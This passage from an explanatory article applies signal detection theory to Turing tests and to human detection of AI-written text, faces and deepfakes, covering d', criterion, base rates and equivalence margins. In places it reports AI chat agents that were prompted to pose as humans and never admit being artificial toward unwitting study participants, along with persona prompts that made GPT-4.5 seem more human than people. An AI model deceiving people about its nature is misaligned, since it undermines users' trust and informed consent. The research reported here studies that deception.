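A d' of zero can occur even when the machine and the person write differently. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure of encoding, where the texts contain nothing that reveals their source, from a failure of readout, where the texts contain that information but the judge doesn't use it properly. They trained simple statistical models to separate people's short answers from GPT-5's, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and the models were right 92.5 per cent of the time. Human judges, reading the same answers in pairs, had a d' of only 0.54 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.19 when asked to find the human's.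 (These are the published values divided by √2, a step that Zhao and colleagues leave out.) People's weak performance was therefore largely a failure of readout.

In the same study, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. GPT-4's own answers tended to be longer, and it tended to choose the longer answer whichever question the researchers asked. When they asked which answer an AI had written, it did fairly well, with a d' of 0.56. When they asked which answer in the same pairs a human had written, its d' fell to −0.78, which means it picked the wrong answer more often than the right one.

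When d' is negative, reversing the judges' verdicts produces a working detector, even if nobody knows what the judges noticed. Judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 in only 27 per cent of games, so reversing every verdict would have made 73 per cent of them correct and raised d' to +0.86. Reversing the verdicts in the Finnish test would not have produced a detector.

This argument proves that the judges' verdicts contained information, but it gives little help in catching machines. We know to swap those verdicts only because the experimenters knew which participant was the machine. The same rule would do badly against ELIZA, which judges identified correctly 77 per cent of the time, because the swapped verdicts would be right only 23 per cent of the time. If half the machines were GPT-4.5 with the persona and half were ELIZA, the swapped verdicts would be right about 48 per cent of the time,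 slightly worse than chance.

A rule that correctly separates human from machine writing in one kind of text may reverse them in another. Laubrock trained a small language model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written news texts. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rank machine-written chat messages as more human than those written by people.

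### Does a win rate of 73 per cent count as a failure?

The Turing test is meant to measure whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person, so someone could object that GPT-4.5 failed. Judges responded to it differently than to people, even if they drew the wrong conclusion. By this standard, the ideal win rate is 50 per cent, and GPT-4.5's rate of 73 per cent is as far from the ideal as 27 per cent would be.

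Jones and Bergen consider this objection and reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer one for their personality or way of expressing themselves. A machine can therefore be better than most people at seeming human, just as it can be better at writing poetry or code.

The reply rebuts the claim that a real person could not have a win rate of 73 per cent. A d' of −0.86 means that a typical conversation with GPT-4.5 seemed more human than about 80 per cent of conversations with people. The other 20 per cent seemed even more human, so GPT-4.5 was well within the human range.

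But the reply doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from people in general. One person might beat most others, but people as a group cannot win more than half their games against each other, because every win for one is a loss for another. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games against a pool of human witnesses, so the verdicts alone are enough to tell that it was not an ordinary member of that pool. To tell whether it was like an unusually convincing member, we would need to know how much win rates vary from person to person, and four games per witness are too few to measure that.

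Whether a machine passed depends on what "indistinguishable" means. If it means that judges cannot reliably identify the machine, GPT-4.5 with the persona passed easily. Turing's game measures this, since he asked how often the interrogator decides wrongly. But GPT-4.5 with the persona failed if the word means that judges respond to the machine just as they respond to people, and LLaMa came closer. By this second measure, GPT-4.5 was nearer to people without its persona (+0.53) than with it (−0.86), because the persona prompt moved it from seeming less human than the average person to seeming more human.

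### Assumptions and corrections

The assumption that the two humps are equally wide is the most likely to cause trouble. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect, and a plain yes/no test can't check it. It could easily be false here, because a machine that plays the same character every time may vary less than a mixed group of people.

Suppose people's hump is one and a half times as wide as the machine's, and the machine seems very slightly more machine-like on average. Trusting judges, whose cut-off is far towards the machine-like end, will mostly call only the oddest witnesses machines, and more of those will be people. They might call the machine human 79 per cent of the time and people 75 per cent, which gives a negative d', although neutral judges would get a positive one. This could explain the undergraduates' −0.19 for GPT-4o, since it is small and the judges were very trusting.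 It can't explain GPT-4.5's −0.86, because three-party judges compare the witnesses directly. If the humps are bell-shaped, these judges pick the machine as the human more than half the time only if it seems less machine-like than people on average, however wide the humps are.

Combining judges can also distort d'. If two judges each have a d' of 1, but one is very suspicious (c = −1) and the other very trusting (c = 1), averaging their hit rates and false-alarm rates before calculating d' gives only 0.62. Calculating d' for each judge and then averaging is better, but requires several verdicts per judge. In the 2024 test each judge played a single game, so only a combined figure is possible. If those judges differed much in how trusting they were, the true sensitivity to GPT-4 was probably somewhat higher than 0.34.

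Calculating d' for each judge creates another problem, because a judge who catches every AI has a hit rate of 100 per cent, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of AIs and to the number of people. A judge who catches four AIs out of four then has a hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. Jones and Bergen used this correction in 2023 when they checked whether using d' instead of plain accuracy changed which judges appeared to do well, and they found no meaningful difference. With so few verdicts, though, the correction largely determines d'. A judge who makes no mistakes about four AIs and four people gets a d' of 2.6, while one who makes no mistakes about 40 of each gets 4.5.

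Three-party tests remove the tendency to say "human", but judges may still prefer one side of the screen. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly tended to choose whichever answer came first. If the machine appears equally often on each side, this preference pushes d' towards zero without changing its sign. A judge with a true d' of 1 and a strong preference for the left might appear to have a d' of 0.79. Researchers can correct for this by calculating separately how often judges choose the left when the machine is on the left and when it is on the right.

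Readers also need to check what a study counts as the signal. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) defines a hit as calling a synthetic face "not real", which makes the AI the signal. Other researchers treat the human as the signal, so a hit is calling a human "human". This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the leaning towards "human" in the 2024 test would be −0.27 instead of +0.27. Some researchers also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which also reverses its sign. It is safest to look for a sentence saying which answer the judges favoured.

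### What confidence ratings add

A judge who is nearly certain of a "human" verdict gives more information than one who is guessing. If judges rate their confidence, researchers can calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate several times, first counting only the most confident "AI" verdicts, then adding the less confident ones, and so on. Each step is equivalent to using a lower cut-off. A graph of these pairs of rates is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

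The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen AI will seem more machine-like to the judge than a randomly chosen person. This equals the proportion correct in a three-party test, so the three-party formula converts it to d'. The shape of the curve also shows whether the judge's impressions of AIs vary as much as those of people, which a single pair of rates cannot show.

Confident judges can still be wrong. In 2024, the judges who wrongly called GPT-4 human were 73 per cent confident on average. Jones and Bergen found in the 2023 test that more confident judges were more often right about AI witnesses, but not about human ones.

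Confidence ratings are most useful when a judge gives nearly everyone the same verdict. In a pilot experiment, Laubrock asked four commercial language models to pick out the AI-written messages in a collection of German chat messages. All four labelled at most 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI, whichever version of the question they got, so they looked almost equally bad at the task from their verdicts alone. Their confidence ratings revealed a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 was generally less sure that the AI messages were human than that the human ones were. The area under its curve was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the question, which corresponds to a d' of between 0.7 and 1.8. It could therefore tell the messages apart fairly well, even though it rarely labelled the AI ones as AI. For GPT-5.4-mini the area was only 0.20 to 0.34, or a d' of about −1.2 to −0.6, which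 means that it was generally more sure that the AI messages were human than that the human ones were.

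## Checking who was compared, and how many times

GPT-4.5's d' of −0.86 comes from 254 games between one machine, playing one character, and people who signed up for a study. Before treating this result as a finding about machines and humans in general, we should check how the researchers chose each side and whether they ran enough games.

### The machine's side

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with fuller methods, explains where the persona prompt came from. In an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, it did best with visitors to Jones and Bergen's public website.

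Choosing the best of many entries inflates the winner's score. Suppose 35 combinations of model and prompt were all exactly as convincing as people, and each played 40 games. Luck alone would typically give the top one a win rate of about 67 per cent. The 73 per cent doesn't have this problem, because Jones and Bergen made their choice before running new games. They also left out 23 people who said they had taken part in a similar experiment.

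Selection limits what the 73 per cent figure describes, as it does when researchers screen synthetic faces before showing them to anyone. GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games without the persona, so 73 per cent is the score of a model and a prompt together. In each game the software also gave the machine a common American first name, a city and a set of languages, and it delayed longer replies more to imitate typing. Someone who reused the prompt without the delays might get a different result.

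One strong entry is enough to show that a machine can beat ordinary people at this game, but not how often machines in general would win, or how GPT-4.5 would do with a different persona, such as a retired plumber. We learn even less from a low score, because a better prompt might raise it, as the persona did for GPT-4.5. The persona seems to work on more than one model, since it raised LLaMa's win rate from 38 to 56 per cent. But it describes only one type of character, and it combines youth, introversion, internet culture and slang, so we don't know which of these mattered. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they don't know how far their results depend on this prompt.

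### The people's side

Jones and Bergen gave the human witnesses the rules of the game, which they also copied into the machines' prompts, but no character to play and no coaching. The witnesses' instructions were therefore closest to those of the machines without a persona. People beat that version of GPT-4.5 in nearly two games out of three, and GPT-4.5 won most of its games only when its prompt included a persona and advice that the people did not get.

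Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Nobody has tested this, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers would randomly split the human witnesses into two groups and give both the usual rules, but give only one group the character description from the machine's prompt. Both groups would play against the same machine with the persona, and the judges would not know there were two groups.

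If the machine won 73 per cent of games against the uncoached people but only about half against the coached ones, the character would explain its lead. If it won about 73 per cent against both, it would have to be doing something else better than people do. It might do better against the coached group, because a forty-year-old pretending to be 19 could be less convincing than one who is just chatting. With about 200 games per group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 73 to 60 per cent.

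Researchers could also pair a coached person with an uncoached one and tell the judges that one of them was a machine. This would measure how much the character helps someone seem human, without using a machine, but it would mean deceiving the judges.

The existing results weakly suggest that youth is not the whole explanation. The students were 21 on average, close to the character's age, and GPT-4.5 still won 69 per cent of its games against them. It won 76 per cent against the Prolific workers, who were 39 on average.

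#### Money and effort

The students took part for course credit, and the Prolific workers earned $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Neither gave them much reason to work hard at seeming human. People beat ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most must have made some effort, though beating ELIZA takes little effort.

Paying witnesses to convince the judge would probably raise the human score, but paying judges to be right might not. Careless guessing pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent, whereas the judges who faced GPT-4.5 were noticing a real difference and misreading it. If money made them look harder without correcting their idea of how people write, they could mistake the machine for the human even more often. Practice might also help, since judges recruited through Prolific became more accurate as they played more games, even without feedback, though students did not.

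#### Shared background

The students' shared background probably helped them as judges, although Jones and Bergen had given the machine some of the same knowledge. Its prompt placed it in San Diego and listed the current psychology courses.

Knowing the witness personally may matter much more. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated a particular person, using data from that person's life. Five strangers chose one imitation's answers more often than the person's own. Seven people who knew the person chose the real answers most often. The groups are tiny, but the reversal shows why anyone describing a machine as "more human than humans" should mention who the judges were.

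### "Not significantly below 50 per cent"

Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis was that judges would be unable to pick out the human when the machine had the persona. They counted this hypothesis as confirmed if the machine's win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. Against students, LLaMa won 45.4 per cent of its games. The probability of a result at least that low by chance was 0.17, which they halved to 0.08 to make the test stricter. That was still above the usual limit of 0.05, so LLaMa passed.

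Under this rule, a machine can pass just because the study is small. Suppose a machine's true win rate is 40 per cent. If it wins 8 games out of 20, the shortfall is not significant and it passes, but if it wins 80 out of 200, the same shortfall is highly significant and it fails.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. They might be equally unsurprising if there were a moderate one. Lakens found 108 articles in a single psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them mistakenly drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

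A confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that fit the data reasonably well. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 67 to 78 per cent. Every value in that range is well above half, so the claim that it beat people doesn't rely on a null result.

LLaMa won 84 of 151 games in the fifteen-minute study, and the interval for its win rate runs from 48 to 63 per cent. It could therefore be exactly matching people or beating them in five games out of eight. The Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 had only 36 games, so its range is even wider.

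### Testing for equality

Researchers can show that a win rate is close enough to 50 per cent for some purpose if they first decide what "close enough" means, though no experiment can prove that it is exactly 50. This method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

Suppose we decide that a difference of up to five points doesn't matter. We then run two tests, one to rule out a true win rate of 45 per cent or less, and the other to rule out 55 per cent or more. If both succeed, we can call the machine equivalent to people within five points. We can get the same answer by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between 45 and 55.

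LLaMa's 90 per cent interval in the fifteen-minute games runs from 49 to 62 per cent, so the data don't support the claim that it was indistinguishable from people. But the lower end is above 45, so we can rule out that LLaMa did more than five points worse than people. If passing only means doing about as well as people or better, LLaMa passed with these judges. Against students it met neither standard, because its true win rate could easily have been below 45 per cent.

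The number of games needed follows from a formula that Lakens gives. For an 80 per cent chance of success, when the true win rate is exactly 50 per cent, it is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857 games

The 1.645 sets the risk of a false claim of equivalence at 5 per cent, and the 1.282 sets the chance of success at 80 per cent. The 0.25 is the variance of a single game with a 50 per cent chance of a win, and 0.05 is the margin. Because the margin is squared, doubling it to ten points cuts the number of games to about 214. If the true win rate were 52 per cent instead of 50, a five-point margin would need about 1,700 games.

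Showing that a machine equals people to within five points takes at least 271 games, even if the machine wins exactly half of them, because with fewer games the interval extends past the five-point margin. No machine played that many in any one of Jones and Bergen's three studies, so none of the studies could show this, though the first two were each large enough to show that GPT-4.5 beat people.

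Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) tested for equivalence in *BEAGLE*. Their system simulates students who are learning to program, and 71 people judged whether records of coding sessions came from the system or from real students. The judges were right in 52.8 per cent of 852 verdicts, a d' of 0.15. The equivalence margin was a d' of 0.3 either side of zero, and the result fell within it (p = 0.038). The 90 per cent interval reached about 0.29, so the result passed only narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 0.25.

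Researchers should have to justify the margin, because so much depends on it. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) argues that they should set it in advance, based on the intended use. A bank worried about fraud might care about a difference of two points, while a game designer might accept ten. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares human and machine labelling of data, bases the margin on how much people ordinarily differ from each other. In an imitation game, researchers would measure how much human witnesses differ in how often judges believe them.

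A third option is to report the smallest margin the data support and let readers decide, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For LLaMa in the fifteen-minute games, that margin is about 12 points.

### Games that share a judge or a witness

All the calculations so far assume that every game is independent. Running 857 games is much cheaper if the same people keep playing, but another game with the same person adds less information than a game with someone new.

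A test might have 250 games but only ten human witnesses, who play 25 games each. If two of them write stiffly and impersonally, the machine will win most of its 50 games against them, and its score will reflect which witnesses took part. The standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of games per witness and r is the correlation between games with the same witness. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 250 games are equivalent to about 74 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to 11.

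People who study lie detection know this problem well. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) note in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* that some speakers seem dishonest most of the time, whether or not they are lying. A few such speakers can create an apparent effect in a small experiment. Judges also differ in skill and in how trusting they are.

Jones and Bergen's design limits repeated comparisons. No two participants met more than once, and no judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona twice. A human witness could be compared with it in up to four games, but if machines were assigned at random, most witnesses would have been compared with it at most twice. Even with a fairly high correlation of 0.3 between games with the same witness, the interval would widen only from 67–78 per cent to about 67–79 per cent.

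Other tests are more vulnerable to counting repeated judgments as independent. *Individual Turing Test* gives a p-value of about 0.00000005 for the strangers' preference for one of the imitations over the real person. There were only five judges, so to get a value that small, the calculation probably treated each of their many choices as independent. Zhao and colleagues asked each of their 3,824 judges for a single verdict. But they had only 239 pairs of answers, so each pair received 16 verdicts. To account for this repetition, they calculated sensitivity separately for each pair.

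#### A model with random effects for both

When judges and witnesses both recur, a mixed-effects model can account for them together. For the three-party test, a simple version is:

probability that judge j picks the machine over witness w = Φ(μ + a_j + b_w)

Φ reverses the z function, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. μ sets the machine's win rate with a typical judge and a typical witness. The term a_j is higher for a judge who is easily fooled, and b_w is higher for a witness who comes across as mechanical. If μ is 0.6, the machine beats a typical witness 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent against a witness whose b_w is 0.5.

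The a and b terms are called random effects because the model treats these judges and witnesses as a sample from a larger population. It estimates how much each group varies and adjusts the uncertainty about μ accordingly. If there are few witnesses and they differ a lot, the interval is wide, as it should be. The model also pulls its estimate for anyone with only a few games towards the average, which limits the influence of one unlucky witness.

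*Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) sets out the equivalent for yes/no verdicts, using speed dating as the example. Each person judges several partners and several partners judge them, much as in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Samara warns that ignoring this overlap can make results look more precise than they are.

Jones and Bergen's tests of win rates against 50 per cent treat the games as independent. Their comparison of the persona and no-persona prompts includes random effects for the judge and the model, but not for the human witness. Adding a witness effect is unlikely to overturn the GPT-4.5 result, for the reason above. It would mainly be useful for roughly estimating how much people vary in seeming human, though four games reveal little about any one person. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so other researchers could try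 it.

A random effect can't account for variation among models or prompts when every game uses the same model and prompt. Playing more games would give a more precise win rate for that combination. To learn about prompts in general, researchers would have to test many of them and treat the prompt as a random effect too.

### What a new test should report

- The exact version of the model, the full prompt and any delay added to replies.
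- How many models and prompts the researchers tried first, and on whom.
- The machine's score with a minimal prompt as well as with the best one.
- The instructions, practice and payment that judges and human witnesses received, and what background they shared.
- The score of a weak machine such as ELIZA.
- Wins and total games for each machine, with a confidence interval, for each group of judges separately.
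- For any claim of equality, the margin and the reason for it, fixed before the first game.
- The number of different judges and human witnesses, how many games each played, and an analysis that allows for both.
- How often judges believed each human witness.

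## Base rates and the value of a single verdict

Jones and Bergen's three-party judges always knew that exactly one of their two witnesses was a machine. Someone who gets a message from a stranger on a dating site doesn't know what share of the accounts there are AIs. It might be one in a hundred or one in three. That share affects both how a judge should answer and how much we should believe the answer.

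### Three different shares

The base rate is the actual share of AIs among the cases a judge meets. The judge's belief about that share may be different, and the share of cases in which the judge says "AI" may match neither. Suppose 10 per cent of a site's accounts are AIs, and a user thinks the figure is 30 per cent but accuses only 5 per cent of the accounts of being AIs. We can't infer from the few accusations that the user thinks AIs are rare, because the user may want to be sure before accusing anyone.

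The three-party design sets both the base rate and the judges' belief about it at one half. It also makes judges say "AI" half the time, regardless of temperament. The relative seriousness of the two errors makes no difference, because a judge who mistakes the AI for the human also mistakes the human for the AI.

In a two-party test, judges have to guess the base rate unless the experimenters reveal it. Even when judges know it, their verdicts may not reflect it. The viewers in *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) knew that half of the videos they saw were deepfakes (fakes made with AI), but they still leaned towards "real" and underestimated the number of fakes.

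Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found the same leaning in 172 people who judged faces and voices, half of which were synthetic. Although participants had been warned that any item could be synthetic and had seen labelled examples of both kinds, they called only 42 per cent of the faces and 47 per cent of the voices synthetic. The criterion, c, was 0.24 for faces and 0.07 for voices. Ivory and colleagues report both values as negative because they treat the human as the signal. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people in several countries, who also judged most items to be human-made when only half were.

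### The best place for the cut-off

Whether a leaning towards "human" is a mistake depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error would be.

Suppose 30 per cent of AIs but only 5 per cent of people would answer a hard question instantly in three flawless paragraphs, and a witness does so. An AI is six times as likely as a person to answer this way, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of AI to human before the conversation gives the odds afterwards.

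The judge should say "AI" if the expected cost of a false accusation is smaller than the expected cost of a miss. The first is the probability that the witness is human times the cost of accusing a human, and the second is the probability that the witness is an AI times the cost of missing one. Rearranging gives the rule for the best cut-off. Say "AI" when

likelihood ratio > (share of humans / share of AIs) × (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss)

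If half the witnesses are AIs and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, and the instant essay is easily enough for an "AI" verdict. If only 10 per cent are AIs, the right-hand side is 9, and the judge should say "human", even though the answer is six times more typical of a machine. But if a miss is three times as bad as a false accusation, the right-hand side falls to 3 and the judge should say "AI".

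For two bell-shaped humps of equal width, the rule translates directly into a criterion:

best c = ln(threshold) / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the threshold is the right-hand side of the rule. The table applies the formula to a judge whose d' is 1.

| Share of AIs | Costs | Threshold | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 50% | False accusation five times as bad | 5 | 1.6 | 13% | 1.7% |
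| 10% | Equal | 9 | 2.2 | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 10% | Miss nine times as bad | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 90% | Equal | 1/9 | −2.2 | 99.65% | 95.5% |

Only the cut-off differs from row to row, because neither the mix nor the costs change how machine-like anyone seems.

When AIs are rare, a judge this good adds little. If 10 per cent are AIs and both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge using the best cut-off is right 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for someone who always says "human" without reading a word. The 2024 judges of GPT-4, with a d' of 0.34, would need a c of about 6.5, so they should almost never say "AI".

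The formula for c assumes that d' is positive, so it doesn't apply to judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona.

### Presuming honesty

People who study lying have worked on this problem longer than people who study AI. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. He thinks this habit is good on the whole, because communication would hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time, though a liar can occasionally exploit it.

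Asking people whether a speaker is lying makes them consider the possibility, so an ordinary lie-detection experiment can't observe their default, which is to believe others without considering deception. It can only measure truth bias, the tendency to answer "honest" even when asked. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example of the default. Psychologists often plant an assistant who poses as another participant, and real participants almost never suspect it. Levine writes that their accuracy "is near zero, not 54%".

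The 54 per cent comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combined results from 24,483 judges. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies, and the average of the two is 54. Levine's colleague Hee Sun Park saw that such an average depends on the mix. In the model that she and Levine developed, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, sets out in words:

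accuracy = (accuracy for truths × share of truths) + (accuracy for lies × share of lies)

With the figures above, judges would be right 60 per cent of the time if nine statements in ten were true and 48 per cent of the time if nine in ten were lies, even though their ability to tell lies from truths would be the same.

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they knew the speaker. We would expect a straight line if judges answered in much the same way whatever the mix. If they had noticed the mix and adjusted their cut-offs to suit it, accuracy would have risen both when most messages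 were honest and when most were lies.

Judges' accuracy at telling AI from people also depends on how many of the witnesses are AI, so a published accuracy figure means little without that proportion. The 2024 judges correctly identified GPT-4 in 46 per cent of its conversations and people in 67 per cent of theirs, which gives an overall accuracy of 56.5 per cent with equal numbers of each. If only 5 per cent of the witnesses had been GPT-4, the same judges would have scored 66 per cent.

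#### Can people adjust?

Levine reports that he has never seen a bias towards "lie" in his own data, even among people he had made suspicious. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, think people fall back on what they know about the situation when they have nothing better to go on, rather than on a fixed default of belief. On this view, people usually say "truth" because most statements are true, and they should say "lie" more often where lying is common.

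To test this, the researchers invented hundreds of players of a trivia game, all of whom denied cheating. Judges first learned how often players with a particular habit, such as a higher-pitched voice, had told the truth. The researchers then told some judges that the game was hard, so most players must have cheated, and told the others that it was easy. When the habit was useless as a clue, judges told the game was hard said "truth" 41 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The better the clue, the less the judges' verdicts depended on what they had been told about the game.

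This pattern fits the formula for the optimal c, in which dividing by a small d' gives the base rate more weight. But the judges didn't follow the formula fully, since the best policy when the clue is useless and both kinds of error are equally bad is to give the more likely answer every time. Their beliefs also moved less than the researchers may have hoped. On average, judges who had heard that the game was hard estimated that 58.5 per cent of players had cheated, and the others estimated 44.5 per cent.

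Judges were less flexible in an earlier experiment with real speakers. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2015) told judges that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the speakers would be honest. Judges who expected mostly truths showed a truth bias, but those who expected mostly lies showed no lie bias in their final verdicts. The expectation influenced them early in each statement, but its effect then faded. Judges in the trivia experiment saw only a label on a screen, and it may be easier to assume the worst about a label than about a person who is talking.

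If Street is right, then as AIs become common, people will more readily judge both humans and machines to be AI. The two-party tests from 2023 to 2025 show no clear trend in how often judges took people for machines, but the tests differed too much for this to be strong evidence.

### What warnings do

In Levine's early experiments, warning people about lies reduced truth bias without removing it. Suspicious judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more people who were telling the truth, so their overall accuracy did not change.

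*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports a very similar result for AI-made faces. Some participants received help of varying intensity before sorting real faces from fake ones. With more intensive help, people caught more fakes but also rejected more real faces. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, with no significant gain for any group, so the help had mainly moved the cut-off for calling a face fake. Ivory and colleagues also mention training that made people more sceptical about faces but no better at classifying them.

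Suppose a warning makes judges ten percentage points more likely to recognise an AI, but also ten points more likely to mistake a person for one. These effects cancel out only when there are equal numbers of AIs and people. If 5 per cent are AIs, accuracy falls by nine points, because there are 19 people for every AI. The warning could still be worthwhile if missing an AI would be disastrous, but success in a laboratory test with equal numbers of each wouldn't show that it was.

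People who get no warning about deepfakes are bad at spotting them. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants watched two videos each before the researchers mentioned deepfakes. Of the 4,032 viewings, 49 per cent were of deepfakes, and in 1,429 of these the viewer took the video for real. Overall accuracy was 51 per cent. These figures imply a hit rate of about 28 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 27 per cent, so viewers could hardly tell deepfakes from real videos. Another team, using clips from the same collection, reported 66 per cent accuracy for people who knew what to look for. The warning may have improved sensitivity there, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

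### Undisclosed teammates and the Turing Hotel

In all the conversation tests described so far, participants knew they were taking part in a test. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody mentions AI. They told 786 people from Prolific only that they would work online with "other participants". Groups of three then spent ten minutes in a text chat, ranking items for surviving a winter emergency, debating a dilemma about a self-driving car or inventing a film plot. Each group included no AIs, one AI or two. The AIs had instructions to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial.

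The researchers waited until after the chat to ask whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. Participants therefore had no reason to test their teammates during the chat, and they couldn't go back and do so after hearing the question.

| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

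The hit rate was 31.7 per cent and the false-alarm rate 27.6 per cent, both counting "not sure" as not saying "AI". Sensitivity was 0.12, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. It was even closer to zero in the groups with two people and one AI, where each person judged one teammate of each kind. The chat logs contained enough information to identify the AI, since a statistical model using them picked it out in 95 per cent of these mixed groups. The model had the advantage of choosing one member from a group that was certain to contain an AI, whereas participants didn't know that theirs did. But it also separated AIs from people almost perfectly without that advantage.

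Yan and colleagues describe the leaning towards "human" as slight, based on a β (the likelihood ratio at the cut-off) of 1.065. But when the two distributions almost coincide, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 wherever the cut-off lies, so β would make almost any judge's leaning look slight. Without the "not sure" answers, c is about 0.38, a stronger leaning than the 2024 judges had towards GPT-4. AIs made up 44 per cent of the teammates, but participants said "AI" for only 29 per cent.

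This is still far from the near-zero suspicion that Levine describes for planted assistants. The researchers raised the possibility of AI by asking about it, and participants then suspected more than a quarter of their human teammates of being AI. We don't know how many participants would have thought of it unprompted.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language-model agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. The participants knew from the start that they were in a test. Everyone was both judge and witness, and at the end each participant had to name all the humans in the room. The organisers didn't tell them how many there were, and the number varied because rooms filled up at random, so a participant might be in a room with three machines.

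Human guests were 72.1 per cent accurate. Half of the guests they named as human were human, and they found 65.8 per cent of the humans. (The paper's text treats humans as the group to be found, but a caption says it was the AIs.) Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. A guesser would manage that one time in eight, so 72.1 per cent is impressive by that standard.

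The three figures also fit together if they all count verdicts on individual guests. If half of the "human" verdicts were wrong, judges mistook as many machines for humans as there were humans they correctly identified. Add the humans they missed, and the total number of errors equals the number of humans. Accuracy therefore equals the share of machines, so 72 per cent of the guests judged would have been machines, and a judge who called everybody AI would have been right just as often.

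On this reading, the judges could tell machines from humans to some extent. They called about 75 per cent of the machines AI and 34 per cent of the humans, which gives a d' of about 1.1. The d' would be the same if the caption were right about which group was which. The judges' ability doesn't show in their accuracy because the mix of machines and humans was so uneven.

The warning probably contributed to the gap between 1.1 in the hotel and 0.12 among the teammates, but the hotel's machines were also much easier to spot. They were small open models with general-purpose prompts. One prompt described a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and provides references, which would be unusual in a three-minute chat.

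### From a verdict to a probability

Experiments measure how often judges say "AI" when the witness is an AI. Someone who hears the verdict wants to know the reverse, how likely the witness is to be an AI now that a judge has said so. Bayes' rule connects the two:

probability of AI after an "AI" verdict = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the 2024 judges each talk to one of 1,000 witnesses, of whom 50 are GPT-4 and the rest are people. With a hit rate of 46 per cent, they call 23 of the machines AI. With a false-alarm rate of 33 per cent, they also call about 314 of the 950 people AI. Of the 337 witnesses they call AI, 23 are machines, so the verdict raises the probability that a witness is a machine only from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

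| Source of the verdict | Hits | False alarms | Probability of AI before | After "AI" | After "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 judges of GPT-4 | 46% | 33% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| 2024 judges of GPT-4 | 46% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 45% |
| Judges of synthetic faces | 34% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 56% |
| An invented detector | 90% | 5% | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| The same detector | 90% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 10% |

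The rates for faces come from an experiment described in a later section, in which judges answered "AI" more often for photographs of real people than for synthetic faces. An "AI" verdict from these judges therefore lowers the probability that a face is synthetic from 50 per cent to 41.

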